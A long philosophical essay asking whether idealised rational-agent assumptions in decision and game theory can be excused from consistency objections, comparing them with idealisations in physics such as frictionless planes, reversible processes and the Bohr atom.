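# Can idealised rational-agent assumptions be exempted from consistency objections?

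## The idealised agent and the objection that it is contradictory

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is uncertain of the outcome. Game theory extends this to situations where the outcome also depends on other agents' choices. Most theories in both fields describe an agent that no real person could match. Its preferences never conflict, it is certain of every theorem of mathematics, and it knows that the other players in a game reason as well as it does. Such assumptions are idealisations. Theorists know that they are false of real agents, but adopt them to simplify a theory or to state a standard.

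Some critics argue that certain of these assumptions are not just false but cannot all be true together, in general or in a given situation, even of an imaginary agent. This is the consistency objection. A common reply, the idealisation defence, is that the objection does not undermine the assumptions because they were only ever an idealisation.

### What the ideal agent is like

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls expected utility theory the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, which concerns how to pursue whatever ends one has. According to the same encyclopedia's *Decision Theory*, the theory assesses only whether an agent's desires and beliefs fit together, leaving aside whether the desires are appropriate and the beliefs reasonable.

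Take a wine grower who must decide whether to pick her grapes today or leave them for another week. Waiting brings a fuller crop, unless hail ruins it. If she is an ideal agent, her preferences over such prospects satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two prospects, she prefers one or is indifferent between them. She always has an answer when someone asks her to compare an early crop with a gamble on the weather.
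- Transitivity: if she prefers a full crop to an early one, and an early one to a ruined one, she prefers a full crop to a ruined one.
- Continuity: some gamble between the best and the worst of three outcomes is exactly as good as the middle one. At some chance of a full crop, with ruin otherwise, she is indifferent between gambling and picking early.
- Independence: mixing the same third prospect into both sides of a comparison, with the same probability, leaves her preference as it was. If she prefers a full crop to an early one, she also prefers a coin toss between a full crop and ruin to a coin toss between an early crop and ruin.

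John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that an agent satisfies these axioms exactly when some function u gives each outcome a number, its utility, such that the agent always prefers the prospect with the higher average utility. The average weights each utility by its probability:

EU(a) = Σ P(s) × u(a, s)

Here a is an act, the sum runs over the possible states s of the world, and P(s) is the agent's credence in s, its degree of belief from 0 to 1. Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given; Leonard Savage later derived both credences and utilities from preferences.

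Suppose that, for the grower, an early crop has a utility of 60, a full crop 90 and a ruined crop 10, and that her credence in hail is 0.3. Picking today has an expected utility of 60 whatever the weather. Waiting has an expected utility of 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 10 = 66, so she should wait. The two acts tie when her credence in hail is 0.375, which is the balancing point that continuity requires. The theorem requires her preferences to agree with these sums, but she does not have to do them herself.

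Her credences must also be coherent, meaning they obey the axioms of probability. No credence is negative, a logical truth has credence 1, and when two claims cannot both be true, her credence that one or the other is true is the sum of her credences in each. Her credences in a claim and its negation therefore add up to 1. (Writers also call preferences coherent when they satisfy the expected-utility axioms, which is a separate matter.)

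The best-known argument for coherence is the Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Suppose the grower has credence 0.6 that hail will fall and credence 0.6 that it will not. If her credence in a claim fixes what she will pay for a ticket worth $1 if the claim is true, she pays 60 cents for a ticket on hail and 60 cents for a ticket on no hail. She has spent $1.20 and exactly one ticket pays out, so she loses 20 cents whatever the weather. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets out the theorem that some such set of bets exists against any betting odds that violate the axioms, and its converse, that none exists against odds that obey them, given suitable limits on the bets. How much this proves is disputed, because the grower could refuse to bet, and a generous bookmaker could reverse every bet and give her a sure gain. For this reason many readers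 follow Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who originated the argument, in treating the loss as a sign of an inconsistency in her attitudes. (The counterpart for preferences is a money pump, a series of trades that guarantees a loss for an agent with circular preferences.) The consistency objection, by contrast, is aimed at the theorist's assumptions about an agent whose attitudes are perfectly coherent.

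When the ideal agent learns something, it updates by conditionalisation, which means its new credence in a claim is its old credence in that claim given the evidence. Suppose the grower gave a falling barometer a probability of 0.8 if hail was coming and 0.4 if not. When the barometer falls, her credence in hail becomes 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.28), or about 0.46. The expected utility of waiting drops to about 53, so she should pick today. Talbott (2008), in *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology*, works through a Dutch book for this rule too, with three bets at different times that together cost the agent two cents whatever happens.

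Logical omniscience is certainty of every logical and mathematical truth. An ideal agent knows at once whether a number with a thousand digits is prime. Part of this already follows from coherence, because an agent with a credence below 1 in a logical truth is open to a sure loss, even if no one has ever proved it. Declan Smithies argues that rationality does require logical omniscience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions this, because someone with no idea whether a logical truth is true seems more reasonable with a credence of 0.5 in it than with full confidence, although only full confidence avoids a sure loss.

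Games call for a further assumption, common knowledge of rationality: every player is rational, every player knows it, every player knows that every player knows it, and so on without end. Suppose Anna runs a café by a harbour and Ben runs the ferry. Ben earns more by sailing in the morning, whatever Anna does. Anna earns 3 by opening early if the ferry sails in the morning and 0 if it sails in the evening, while ordinary hours earn her 2 in either case. She should open early only if her credence in a morning sailing is above two-thirds, and her belief that Ben is rational gives her that confidence. Larger games need longer chains of belief, in which Ben's choice depends on what he thinks Anna thinks about him. Common knowledge of rationality supplies the whole chain. The textbook *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) links it to a procedure that strikes out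 every strategy that does worse than some other strategy whatever the opponents do, then repeats this on the smaller game that remains. In an example from *Uncommon Belief in Rationality* (2024), three players choose numbers. Reasoning about the others' rationality first leads a player to expect choices no higher than 7, and common belief in rationality leads everyone to choose 1.

### Describing, judging and advising

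Theorists use this agent in three ways. An economist may use it to describe behaviour, for instance to predict how growers will respond to cheaper hail insurance. A philosopher may use it to state a standard, by which a grower who forgoes expected utility is irrational however many of her neighbours do the same. An adviser may use it to tell her what to do next week. Weirich (2018), in *Change in the Decision Sciences*, stresses that descriptive and normative models must be tested differently. We need empirical evidence to tell whether people have the mental powers of the model's agents, but a priori argument to tell whether the model's principles hold for agents with those powers.

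Even if an ideal is the right standard, real people may not do better by getting as near to it as they can. *Why Ideal Epistemology?* defends ideal norms of belief as genuine norms that apply to actual people, even though actual people break them, but warns that moving closer to the ideal may not always be an improvement. Woods (1997) goes further in *The Normative Impotence of Ideal Models*, and argues that because the ideal reasoner perseveres with problems that take an explosive amount of computation to solve, a real person would be irrational to try to imitate it. This counts heavily against the ideal as a source of advice, but less against it as a standard, unless one also holds that nobody ought to do what they cannot do.

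A defence of the idealised agent may justify one use of it but not another. Good predictions give an economist a reason to keep a model, but they don't give a philosopher a reason to blame anyone for departing from it.

### False assumptions and contradictory ones

No one is close to logically omniscient. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* repeats a calculation by the philosopher Christopher Cherniak about a person with just 140 logically independent beliefs. Checking them for consistency would involve about 1.4 × 10⁴² cases, which would take an extremely fast supercomputer 20 billion years. (The encyclopedia describes the cases as pairs of beliefs, but 140 beliefs form only 9,730 pairs; the figure is 2¹⁴⁰, the number of ways to assign true or false to each belief.) The assumption of logical omniscience is therefore false of every human being, but it is not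 contradictory, because the table of cases is finite and a being with enough time could work through it.

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) describe a bet with two options. One pays the value of the 10¹⁰⁰-th binary digit of π, either 0 or 1, and the other pays 0.6 for certain. Standard decision theory recommends working out the digit and choosing accordingly. That advice is useless to anyone who cannot work out the digit, and for them the sensible choice seems to be the 0.6. But an agent who knew the digit could take the bet without any paradox.

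Inconsistency is a more serious charge, and it comes in three forms.

In its bluntest form, the objection is that the assumptions contradict each other whatever situation the agent is in. This is not true of the four preference axioms in ordinary cases, because anyone who ranks prospects by expected utility satisfies all four, as the grower does. The objection does apply to a norm of believing every truth. Suppose hail is coming and the grower is unsure of it. The norm requires her to believe both that hail is coming and that she is unsure of it. Once she complies, she is no longer unsure, so the second belief is false. *Why Ideal Epistemology?* uses this pattern of argument to reject the norm, and reports similar problems for other readings of it. Decision theorists do not demand belief in every truth, but the example shows how easily problems can arise once an ideal covers an agent's beliefs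 about its own beliefs.

Other assumptions contradict each other only in some situations. Oesterheld and colleagues describe an offer made to an artificial agent. One option pays 1/2 for certain, and the other pays 1 if the agent's program, run on this very problem, picks the certain option, and 0 otherwise. A logically omniscient agent that chooses optimally without randomising can work out its own choice in advance. If it knows that it will take the certain 1/2, the other option is worth 1, so it should switch. But if it knows that it will take the other option, that option is worth 0, so it should switch back. No agent can therefore satisfy all these assumptions when facing this offer, although the bet on π raised no such difficulty for an agent with the same powers. Game theory has similar cases. Ismail (2022), in *Mutual knowledge of rationality and correct beliefs in n-person games*,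 proves that in n-person games players cannot, in general, know both that the others are rational and that the others' beliefs are correct. The two assumptions are consistent in two-player games where one player's gain is the other's loss.

Finally, the assumptions may be consistent with each other and still contradict the agent's being a computable part of the world. Whether they do depends on how much logic the agent has to know. A program can check any formula of propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not", by running through a finite table, though this may take a long time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that no decision procedure exists for logical truth in general. A program that was certain of all the logical truths and of nothing else would amount to such a procedure, so no such program can exist, however fast the computer. The argument does not apply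 to a being that is outside the physical world and does not compute its beliefs, and the two sides disagree partly over whether decision theory is about such beings.

### The comparison with frictionless planes

Defenders of the ideal agent usually appeal to physics. *Idealization, epistemic logic, and epistemology* likens complaints about agents who know every propositional tautology to complaints that frictionless planes are unrealistic, since both idealisations are bad models for some purposes and entirely suitable for others. Colyvan (2013), in *Idealisations in normative models*, goes further, suggesting that many so-called norms of rationality are simplifications that make the theorist's work easier, like the assumption in fluid mechanics that fluids are incompressible.

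This is a good reply to the charge of falsity. A block on a frictionless slope of 30 degrees accelerates at 4.9 metres per second squared. With a coefficient of friction of 0.1 it accelerates at about 4.05, and with 0.01 at about 4.82. The frictionless result is therefore a fair guide to slippery slopes, and a physicist who wants more accuracy can put the friction back. De-idealisation means replacing an idealised assumption with a more realistic one in this way and seeing what happens to the results. Weirich does the same for decision theory. He begins with an agent who knows exactly what each act would lead to, then drops that assumption and arrives at expected utility. He keeps the principle of choosing the act with the greatest utility throughout.

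The comparison assumes, however, that the ideal agent is logically possible, as a frictionless plane is. Saatsi's *Models, Idealisations, and Realism* (2015) quotes the philosopher David Lewis as saying that frictionless planes, ideal gases and ideally rational belief systems all "exist as parts of other worlds than our own". The consistency objection amounts to denying this of ideally rational belief systems. Weirich treats a model as the set of possible worlds that meet certain conditions. If the conditions contradict each other outright, no world meets them, and every general claim about the worlds in the model is trivially true. It would then be true both that every rational choice in the model maximises utility and that every one minimises it.

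The other two forms of the objection are less serious. If the contradiction arises only in some situations, the set contains worlds, but none in which those situations occur, and the theorist can keep the model by not applying it to them. If the contradiction is with computability, the set also contains worlds, but the agents in them are not computers.

Saatsi observes that scientists use some models that are internally inconsistent, so even an outright contradiction may not be enough to reject a model. Objecting that any idealisation is contradictory therefore leaves three questions open: whether the assumption is contradictory or merely false, whether there are consistent, more realistic cases near it, and whether the results in those cases approach the ideal result, as the block's acceleration approaches 4.9.

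## When a contradictory idealisation does no harm in science

A physicist who leaves out friction can be doing either of two things. She may be describing the real block inexactly, by giving its acceleration as 4.9 metres per second squared when it is really 4.82. Or she may be describing an imaginary block on a slope without friction, whose acceleration is exactly 4.9 and therefore close to that of the real one. Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, calls the inexact description an approximation and the imaginary block an idealisation. (Most writers use "idealisation" for the false assumption itself.)

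Someone who ignores friction on a slope may be describing the real slope inexactly or an imaginary frictionless slope exactly. The difference hardly matters in this case, but it matters a great deal when the imaginary system is impossible, because an inexact description of a real thing can be useful even if nothing fits it exactly. One of Norton's examples is a colony of bacteria that keeps doubling. Biologists describe its growth with a smooth exponential curve, which is never quite right because bacteria come in whole numbers, but which gets more accurate as the colony grows. The curve would not be exactly right for an infinite colony, though, because the equation would reduce to infinity equals infinity.

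### Capsules, ellipsoids and spheres

Norton makes the point more precisely with three solids that grow without end, following the ratio of surface area to volume in each. The value the ratio approaches is a limit property. The solid at the end of the series, if there is one, is a limit system.

If we cut a ball of radius 1 in half and put a cylinder of length a between the halves, the resulting capsule has a surface area of 2πa + 4π and a volume of πa + 4π/3. As a grows, the ends matter less, and the ratio of surface area to volume approaches 2. The limit system is an infinitely long cylinder, and its ratio is also 2, because each unit of its length has an area of 2π and a volume of π.

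Suppose the ball is instead stretched in one direction into an ellipsoid of half-length a. Its volume is 4πa/3 and, as a grows, its surface area comes close to π²a, so the ratio of surface area to volume approaches 3π/4, or about 2.356. The middle of the ellipsoid gets straighter, and the limit system is again the infinite cylinder, whose ratio is 2. The two figures differ because every ellipsoid, however long, tapers along its whole length. A long one fills only two-thirds of the cylinder that just encloses it, but has about 79% of that cylinder's curved surface. Using the infinite cylinder to estimate the ratio for a very long ellipsoid would therefore give a figure about 15% too low, and making the ellipsoid longer would not remove the error.

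Finally, suppose the ball grows but stays a sphere. Its ratio of surface area to volume is 3/r, where r is its radius, so the ratio approaches 0 as the ball grows. But there is no limit system, because a sphere is the set of points at a fixed distance from a centre, and no point in space is infinitely far from another.

| Solid | Ratio at size 10 | Ratio at size 100 | Value approached | Limit system and its ratio |
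|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capsule with a cylinder of length a | 2.118 | 2.013 | 2 | Infinite cylinder, 2 |
| Ellipsoid of half-length a | 2.367 | 2.356 | 2.356 | Infinite cylinder, 2 |
| Sphere of radius r | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0 | None |

The infinite sphere is a contradiction in terms, yet the limit of 0 for the ratio of surface area to volume is good information about large spheres. A ratio below 0.001, for instance, requires a radius above 3,000. A geometer can therefore restate a result about "the infinite sphere" as one about finite spheres without losing anything. This is the best case for the idealisation defence. A contradictory limit does no harm if a series of consistent cases leads towards it and the theorist uses only the value that those cases approach. A consistent idealisation can still mislead, as in the ellipsoid example, where the infinite cylinder gives the wrong answer.

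### A process that changes and does not change

Thermodynamics has relied on a contradictory idealisation for nearly two centuries. Textbooks describe a reversible process as a system, such as a gas in a cylinder, passing slowly through a series of equilibrium states. But a system in equilibrium does not change, so it cannot pass through such a series. *The Impossible Process* (Norton, 2016) proposes treating "reversible process" as a label for a set of real processes, none of which is in equilibrium.

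An example shows why the contradiction never caused engineers trouble. Suppose a mole of ideal gas, kept at 300 kelvin, doubles its volume by pushing up a piston loaded with weights. If someone removes half the load at once, the gas does 1,247 joules of work. If they remove it in ten stages, so that the gas expands by the same proportion each time, the gas does 1,670 joules, and in a hundred stages 1,723. The formula for a reversible expansion gives 1,729. No real expansion reaches that figure, because the gas moves the piston only when the pressures on its two sides differ, but an engineer can get as close as she likes by using more stages.

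*Infinite Idealizations in Science*, by Fletcher, Palacios and colleagues, reports another way to remove the contradiction. Giovanni Valente, building on the work of the physicist Tatiana Ehrenfest-Afanassjeva, treats the textbook curve as a piece of mathematics rather than a process. Real processes come close to it by repeatedly leaving equilibrium slightly and regaining it. Both accounts remove the contradictory process and keep the figure of 1,729 joules. The figure has limits, however, because at the scale of single molecules random thermal motion overwhelms such small differences in pressure. Suppressing that motion creates entropy, so real processes do not approach the reversible ideal.

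When a limit system behaves differently from the finite systems leading to it, physicists go by the finite systems. Norton considers a row of equal masses with springs between them. A finite row at rest stays at rest unless something disturbs it. The equations for an infinite row also allow it to start moving spontaneously, with energy that comes from nowhere. Physicists therefore add conditions that exclude such motions. The same policy in decision theory would require theorists to correct the ideal agent whenever it behaves differently from nearly ideal agents. A philosopher who treats the ideal as a standard might refuse, and say that the nearly ideal agents fall short of it.

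### Idealisations that remove too much

In 1994 the philosopher C. A. Hooker distinguished reversible idealisations from degenerate ones. A reversible idealisation changes only quantities, such as friction, and a theorist can undo it by changing them back. A degenerate idealisation removes structure essential to the theory, and no adjustment of quantities restores it.

One of Norton's cases shows how structure can disappear in this way. After two hard balls collide, it takes six numbers to describe their motion, three components of velocity for each ball. Conservation of momentum gives three equations and conservation of energy gives one, so two more are needed. These come from the shape of the balls, because each pushes the other at right angles to the plane in which they touch. This works however small the balls are, but points have no plane of contact, so if a physicist shrinks the balls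 to points, the laws no longer determine how they move after a collision.

Hooker applied his distinction to theories of rationality. Cherniak had complained that such theories set ideals that finite agents cannot reach. Hooker read this as a charge of degeneracy, and thought it called for a more radical break with formal theories than Cherniak had in mind.

The ideal agent might lack any structure for deciding what to think about and for how long. A real wine grower has to decide which forecasts to study and when to stop calculating. If she knew every logical consequence of her evidence at once, she would face neither decision, and a theory about such growers would need no variable for the time they spend thinking. Knuuttila and Morgan (2019), in *Deidealization*, give an example from economics. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight gave "economic man" perfect knowledge and perfect foresight,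 but he later described this figure as a slot machine, with no intelligence or power of reasoning. To make economic man realistic, an economist would have to add the ability to reason as well as some ignorance.

An idealisation can be degenerate without being contradictory. Logical omniscience is consistent, but a logically omniscient agent may still be useless for studying how people decide what to work out. The harm from the missing structure depends on the question. Colliding points conserve momentum just as balls do, so a physicist who wants only the total momentum loses nothing by using points. Similarly, a logically omniscient agent may be a good model of someone choosing between two simple bets, but a bad model of someone wondering whether a proof is worth attempting. Hooker's charge is therefore strongest against theories that claim to cover every kind of choice.

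### Why the details are hard to put back

Friction is easy to restore because it is a single term in an equation and leaves the other terms alone. Knuuttila and Morgan argue that most models are not like this. They divide the work of de-idealisation into four kinds:

- Recomposing, which means adding causes that the model left out. These often depend on each other and on causes already in the model, so adding one alters the rest. Causes that are too small to matter singly may also matter together.
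- Reformulating, which means changing the mathematics that holds the model together. Economists study saving with a model of two generations, one working and one retired. A third generation of children would make it more realistic but harder to handle.
- Concretising, which means giving definite content to an abstract concept. Health economists make "utility" usable by turning it into quality-adjusted life years, which score a year of life on a scale from 0 for death to 1 for full health.
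- Situating, which means fitting the model to a particular kind of case. When economists moved the model of supply and demand from goods to labour, they had to reinterpret unemployment as something that people choose.

According to Knuuttila and Morgan, scientists often begin with something simple, although philosophers who speak of reversing an idealisation also tend to assume that scientists began with a full description and stripped it down. Expected utility theory seems to have begun simply. Von Neumann and Morgenstern started from axioms about preference rather than a detailed account of a person, so their successors have no fuller version to go back to. They have to invent the more realistic agent, and may invent several different ones.

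Rice (2018), in *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*, argues against the assumption that a model can be divided into an accurate part that provides the explanation and a false part that does no harm. One of his examples is the eider, a sea duck that dives for mussels in the Arctic. Eiders dive most at the beginning and end of each foraging cycle, when the currents are strong and diving is least rewarding. In 2010 Heath and colleagues explained this with a model that calculates, for each minute of a 372-minute tidal cycle, whether a duck would gain most energy by diving, resting on the water or climbing onto the ice. Once they included the demands of digestion, the model predicted the ducks' behaviour better than simpler versions did.

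But such models assume an infinite population, asexual reproduction and selection pressures that never change. Rice points out that these assumptions misdescribe natural selection, the process that the explanation invokes. Biologists can't dismiss them as irrelevant, because the mathematics depends on them.

This is a serious problem for anyone who defends a contradictory assumption by claiming that it distorts only what does not matter. It is less serious for someone who follows Norton and compares whole models along a series, since that does not require separating the true assumptions from the false ones. For example, if half the gene copies in a population are of one variant, chance alone typically changes that share by about 5 percentage points in a generation when there are 50 animals, but by about half a point when there are 5,000. A biologist can therefore estimate how far an infinite-population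 model is from a real population without first deciding which parts of the model are accurate.

Rice and Norton disagree about the boiling of a liquid. In statistical mechanics, a perfectly sharp transition from liquid to gas appears only in the limit of infinitely many particles, although a kettle holds a finite number. Rice regards the limit as essential, because the techniques that show which details of the liquid are irrelevant depend on it. Norton answers this kind of argument by pointing out that physicists can take the limit of a property without supposing that any infinite system exists. His example is the curve (x/L)²ⁿ, which is smooth for every finite n. At x = 0.9L its height is 0.81 when n is 1 and less than a billionth when n is 100, while at x = 1.1L it rises from 1.21 to about 190 million. For large n, the curve is almost indistinguishable from a well with vertical walls. On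 this view, real boiling is continuous but too abrupt for anyone to tell from a true discontinuity. If it were truly discontinuous, matter could not consist of finitely many atoms. Norton seems to have the better argument, because Rice's examples show that physicists need the mathematics of the limit, but not that they need to suppose an infinite system exists.

Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, accept that nobody can undo every idealisation in a model, since that would take a complete description of the world, but they deny that anyone needs to. On their account, we can place some trust in a model if it is close to something more realistic, even if that is also idealised. What counts as close depends on the model's purpose.

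The strictest way to show that an idealisation gives nearly the right results is to vary a parameter. The ideal gas law ignores the attraction between molecules and the space they take up, and the van der Waals equation adds a constant to account for each. For a mole of nitrogen at 300 kelvin, the two laws give pressures that differ by less than 0.1% in a 25-litre vessel and by about 4% in a 0.25-litre one. The van der Waals equation is not exact either, but comparing the two shows where the ideal gas law is safe to use.

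When there is no suitable parameter, physicists compare models of different kinds. The earliest models of black holes were perfectly symmetrical, and many long suspected that the symmetry produced the singularities inside them. Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking later proved that singularities occur under much more general conditions. They defined a singularity by paths that come to an end instead of by infinite curvature, so Luo and Chua speak of conceptual continuity rather than convergence. Luo and Chua also allow comparisons across fields of physics, such as using electromagnetic waves to argue that gravitational waves carry energy.

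Luo and Chua's last method is to refine a model repeatedly and see whether its predictions move closer to measurements. Newton's theory of gravity at first yielded only about half the observed rotation of the Moon's orbit. The mathematician Alexis Clairaut then carried the calculation one step further and removed the discrepancy. Luo and Chua grant that some readers will not want to call this de-idealisation, but insist that it is a way of justifying an idealised model.

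### Inconsistent theories with no consistent parent

Norton's remedy requires consistent cases to use instead, and scientists do not always have any. In Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom, an electron circles the nucleus without radiating. Yet Bohr calculated the orbits with classical physics, according to which the electron would radiate and the atom would collapse in about a hundred-billionth of a second. Quantum mechanics, which could explain why atoms are stable, was not developed until more than a decade later.

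Luo and Chua argue that agreement with measurement justified Bohr's model of the atom while it was in use. The model's value for the Rydberg constant, which fixes the wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits, matched experiment to three figures. Physicists gave the model up in the 1920s partly because every refinement still left discrepancies with experiment.

Classical electrodynamics, the theory of charges and fields that engineers still use, may be a more lasting example. The philosopher Mathias Frisch argued in 2004 that the theory, as physicists ordinarily apply it to charged particles, is inconsistent. When an electron circles in a steady magnetic field, the magnetic force always acts at right angles to its motion, so by Newton's second law its speed never changes. But the electron is accelerating because its direction changes, and Maxwell's equations imply that an accelerating charge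 radiates energy. If energy is conserved, the electron must slow down.

Physicists avoid trouble by either taking the field as given and calculating the motion, or taking the motion as given and calculating the radiation. In a field of 1 tesla, a slow electron makes about 28 billion circuits a second and radiates about 14 trillionths of its energy on each. A physicist can treat its speed as constant over a thousandth of a second, when it loses only 0.04% of its energy, but not over 2.6 seconds, when it loses nearly two-thirds.

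F. A. Muller and Gordon Belot replied in 2007 that the contradiction comes from leaving out the force that the electron's own field exerts on it. With that force included, the energy balances, at least if the charge is spread over a small region. But the field of a point charge is infinite at the charge, and attempts to deal with this have led to further problems, such as solutions in which a charge accelerates for ever with nothing pushing it. Frisch later conceded that the formal inconsistency was less telling than he had suggested, but maintained that no existing treatment of these problems gives the tidy theory his critics wanted. He and his critics disagree partly about whether the theory is the equations that physicists use or the best consistent system that someone can build from them.

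The more accurate quantum theory of charges and fields is not an obviously consistent parent theory either. When Freeman Dyson extended it in 1949, he had no general proof that the series he used for its calculations converged, and he defended his methods by pointing to their success. Luo and Chua note that physicists did not explain why such procedures work until the 1970s.

Scientists can rely on a theory that is inconsistent, or that nobody has shown to be consistent, even if they can't derive it from a consistent one. This is safe because they can use experiments to find out how large the theory's errors are and where they start to matter. An economist who uses the ideal of a rational agent to predict behaviour has a similar check, but a philosopher who uses it as a standard does not, because no experiment measures how far a norm of rationality is from the correct one. It therefore matters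 much more to the philosopher whether there are consistent cases close to the ideal.

### Three questions for each assumption

Since contradictory idealisations can be harmless and consistent ones can mislead, the three questions need a separate answer for each assumption about ideal agents:

1. Is the assumption contradictory or merely false? If it is contradictory only in certain situations or combinations, the theorist must specify which.
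2. Are there consistent, more realistic cases near it? For the infinite sphere there are all the finite ones. For an ideal agent they might be agents who occasionally make mistakes, or who can calculate only for a limited time. If there are none, nothing remains once the theorist discards the contradictory agent.
3. Do results in those cases approach the ideal result? They may approach a different one, as the ellipsoid's ratio does, or they may never settle. Norton describes a square that someone divides into ever smaller black and white squares. Half of it is black at every stage, but the colour at a given point can run white, white, black, black, and so on for ever.

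The answer to the third question may also depend on how the ideal is approached. As capsules and ellipsoids of radius 1 get longer, both come to resemble an infinite cylinder, but the capsules' ratio of surface area to volume approaches 2, while the ellipsoids' approaches 2.356. So anyone who calls an agent "nearly ideal" has to say in what respect, and give a reason to think that real agents are close to the ideal in that respect rather than some other.

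## Arguments for exempting models of rationality

Philosophers and economists have several reasons for tolerating false assumptions about rational agents. Most were meant for assumptions that are false but not contradictory, and whether any of them also excuses a contradiction is a separate question.

### Norms as simplifications

Colyvan's defence compares theories of rationality with scientific models. It can be set out in four steps:

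1. Scientists make false assumptions for convenience. Ecologists treat growth rates as constant, for example, and astronomers ignore the gravity of distant bodies.
2. Many supposed norms of rationality are conveniences of the same kind.
3. The falsity of such an assumption is no objection to it, provided that the model still serves its purpose.
4. So it is no objection to many supposed norms that real people do not conform to them.

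The proviso in the third step matters because the same idealisation can suit one purpose and not another. Water flowing at 10 metres per second becomes only about 0.002% denser when an obstacle stops it, so a naval architect can treat it as incompressible, but a sonar engineer can't because sound is a wave of compression.

Roussos (2021), in *Normative Formal Epistemology as Modelling*, argues that philosophers who use mathematics to say what people ought to believe are best understood as modellers. If they were stating a theory, many of their claims would be false and they would have no clear method for deciding which to take seriously. Modellers can use a model's "key", which, like the key to a map, specifies which of the model's results apply to the world. In one of Roussos's examples, the fish population of a pond, as a fraction of the most the pond can hold, goes from N one week to 4N(1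 − N) the next. If the population is at exactly half the pond's capacity, the equation implies that it will reach capacity a week later and die out the week after. An ecologist would dismiss the sudden extinction as an artefact of the equation, but could still use the equation to study how crowding slows growth.

A key for interpreting expected utility theory would have to separate the axioms that are norms from those that are conveniences. Beck and Jahn (2021), in *Normative Models and Their Success*, think that only transitivity can confidently be called a norm. They regard continuity as a mathematical convenience and completeness as usually a simplification, and they leave the status of independence open. On this view, a wine grower who cannot compare selling her vineyard with leaving it to her children is harder to model but not necessarily irrational.

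Colyvan's scientific examples are all consistent, so they support excusing false assumptions but not contradictory ones. But his view suggests that if a set of assumptions is contradictory and one of them is a mere convenience, the theorist can drop that one and keep the norms. In the offer described earlier, an agent chooses between a certain 1/2 and an option that pays 1 if the agent's own program picks the certain 1/2. If logical omniscience is only a convenience, this offer is a case where it stops being convenient. If the contradiction is between genuine norms, however, the comparison with incompressible fluids doesn't help, because nobody adopted those norms for convenience.

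### Explaining and predicting behaviour

Weatherson, in *The End of Decision Theory*, thinks that decision theory describes how a certain kind of idealised decider decides, not how we should decide, and that this description helps to explain what real people do. In his view we should not even try to be more like these deciders, since much of what they do makes sense only because they differ from us. Decision theory is useful when the differences are small enough to ignore in an explanation.

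The economist George Akerlof's 1970 account of the used-car market is an explanation of this kind. Suppose that cars are worth between nothing and $10,000 to their owners, with all values equally common, and that each car is worth 50% more to buyers. Owners know what their cars are worth, but buyers don't. At a price of $6,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. Those cars are worth an average of $3,000 to their owners and $4,500 to buyers, so a perfectly rational buyer refuses to pay $6,000. The same thing happens at every other price, so no cars are sold. Real buyers are not perfectly rational, but they would have to overestimate the average value of the cars on sale by a third before they agreed to pay. The explanation therefore works even if buyers are only roughly rational.

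On Weatherson's view, it is no objection to an ideal that nobody can attain it, since nobody is supposed to, but this reasoning does not excuse a contradictory ideal. If the assumptions contradict each other in some situation, no decider could satisfy them there, so there is no fact about how such a decider decides. A defender could instead appeal to consistent deciders who are nearly ideal, but would then have to show that such deciders exist and that their choices approach the ideal ones.

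Economists often give a bolder defence, which goes back to a 1953 essay by Milton Friedman. In his example, an expert billiards player makes his shots as if he knew the equations that govern the balls. The player doesn't solve any equations, but someone who did could predict his shots. Friedman concluded that economists should judge a theory by whether it predicts what it is supposed to predict, not by whether its assumptions are realistic. On this view, firms and consumers need only behave as if they maximised something.

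Critics of this approach have proposed models meant to describe how people really make decisions, including their biases and rules of thumb. Moscati (2024), in *Behavioural and heuristic models are as-if models too*, argues that the mechanisms in some of these models are also too demanding for anyone to carry out, consciously or unconsciously. In cumulative prospect theory, for example, a well-known behavioural model, a 1% chance of winning a prize gets a weight of about 5.5%, using the values that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman estimated in 1992. Calculating this weight involves raising both 0.01 and 0.99 to the power 0.61, which few people do when they decide whether to gamble. Moscati defends as-if models with a form of antirealism that he distinguishes from traditional instrumentalism, the view that theories are just tools for prediction. If he is right about the behavioural models,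 it is unfair to reject the ideal agent merely because nobody could do its calculations.

Psychologists sometimes assume rationality because they need it for measurement. Someone who refuses to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it hails may doubt that hail is coming, or may dislike gambling. An experimenter who sees only the refusal cannot separate the person's credences from their utilities without assuming something about how the two fit together. Lee's (2010) *Reclaiming Davidson's Methodological Rationalism as Galilean Idealization in Psychology* argues that the philosopher Donald Davidson used rationality assumptions in this way in his early experiments with Patrick Suppes. For Davidson they were "practical conceits" for dealing with problems of method. Lee adds that later work undermined the theory Davidson was testing, but that psychologists still use the method.

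The as-if defence does not easily extend to contradictory assumptions. An inconsistent model can predict well, as Bohr's model of the atom did, but in ordinary logic contradictory assumptions imply every prediction, including all the wrong ones. An economist who uses them must therefore have some rule for choosing which predictions to draw, and any success is partly due to that rule. It is also unclear what it would mean to behave as if one satisfied the assumptions in a situation where no agent could satisfy them. We understand the comparison with billiards, by contrast, because we can imagine a player who solves the equations.

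### Standards that nobody can meet

Predictive success is irrelevant to philosophers who treat the ideal agent as a standard. They must instead answer the objection that people are not obliged to do what they cannot do.

*Why Ideal Epistemology?* answers it with the linguist Angelika Kratzer's account of "ought", on which someone ought to do whatever they do in all the best possibilities that the circumstances leave open. The circumstances we treat as fixed vary with the conversation. For example, Kerry ought to return her library books by six o'clock. But given that it is 5:40 and she is an hour away, she ought to return them tomorrow and pay a fine. Both statements can be true, because we treat her distance from the library as fixed only in the second.

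The paper applies this to belief. Ideal and nonideal epistemologists rank states of belief in the same order, but nonideal epistemologists treat some human limitations as fixed. If we set those limitations aside, we can still ask which state is best, and the answer is a standard for us even though we can't meet it. The paper also argues that only the ideal standard is free of convention, because no single list of human limitations is the correct one to hold fixed.

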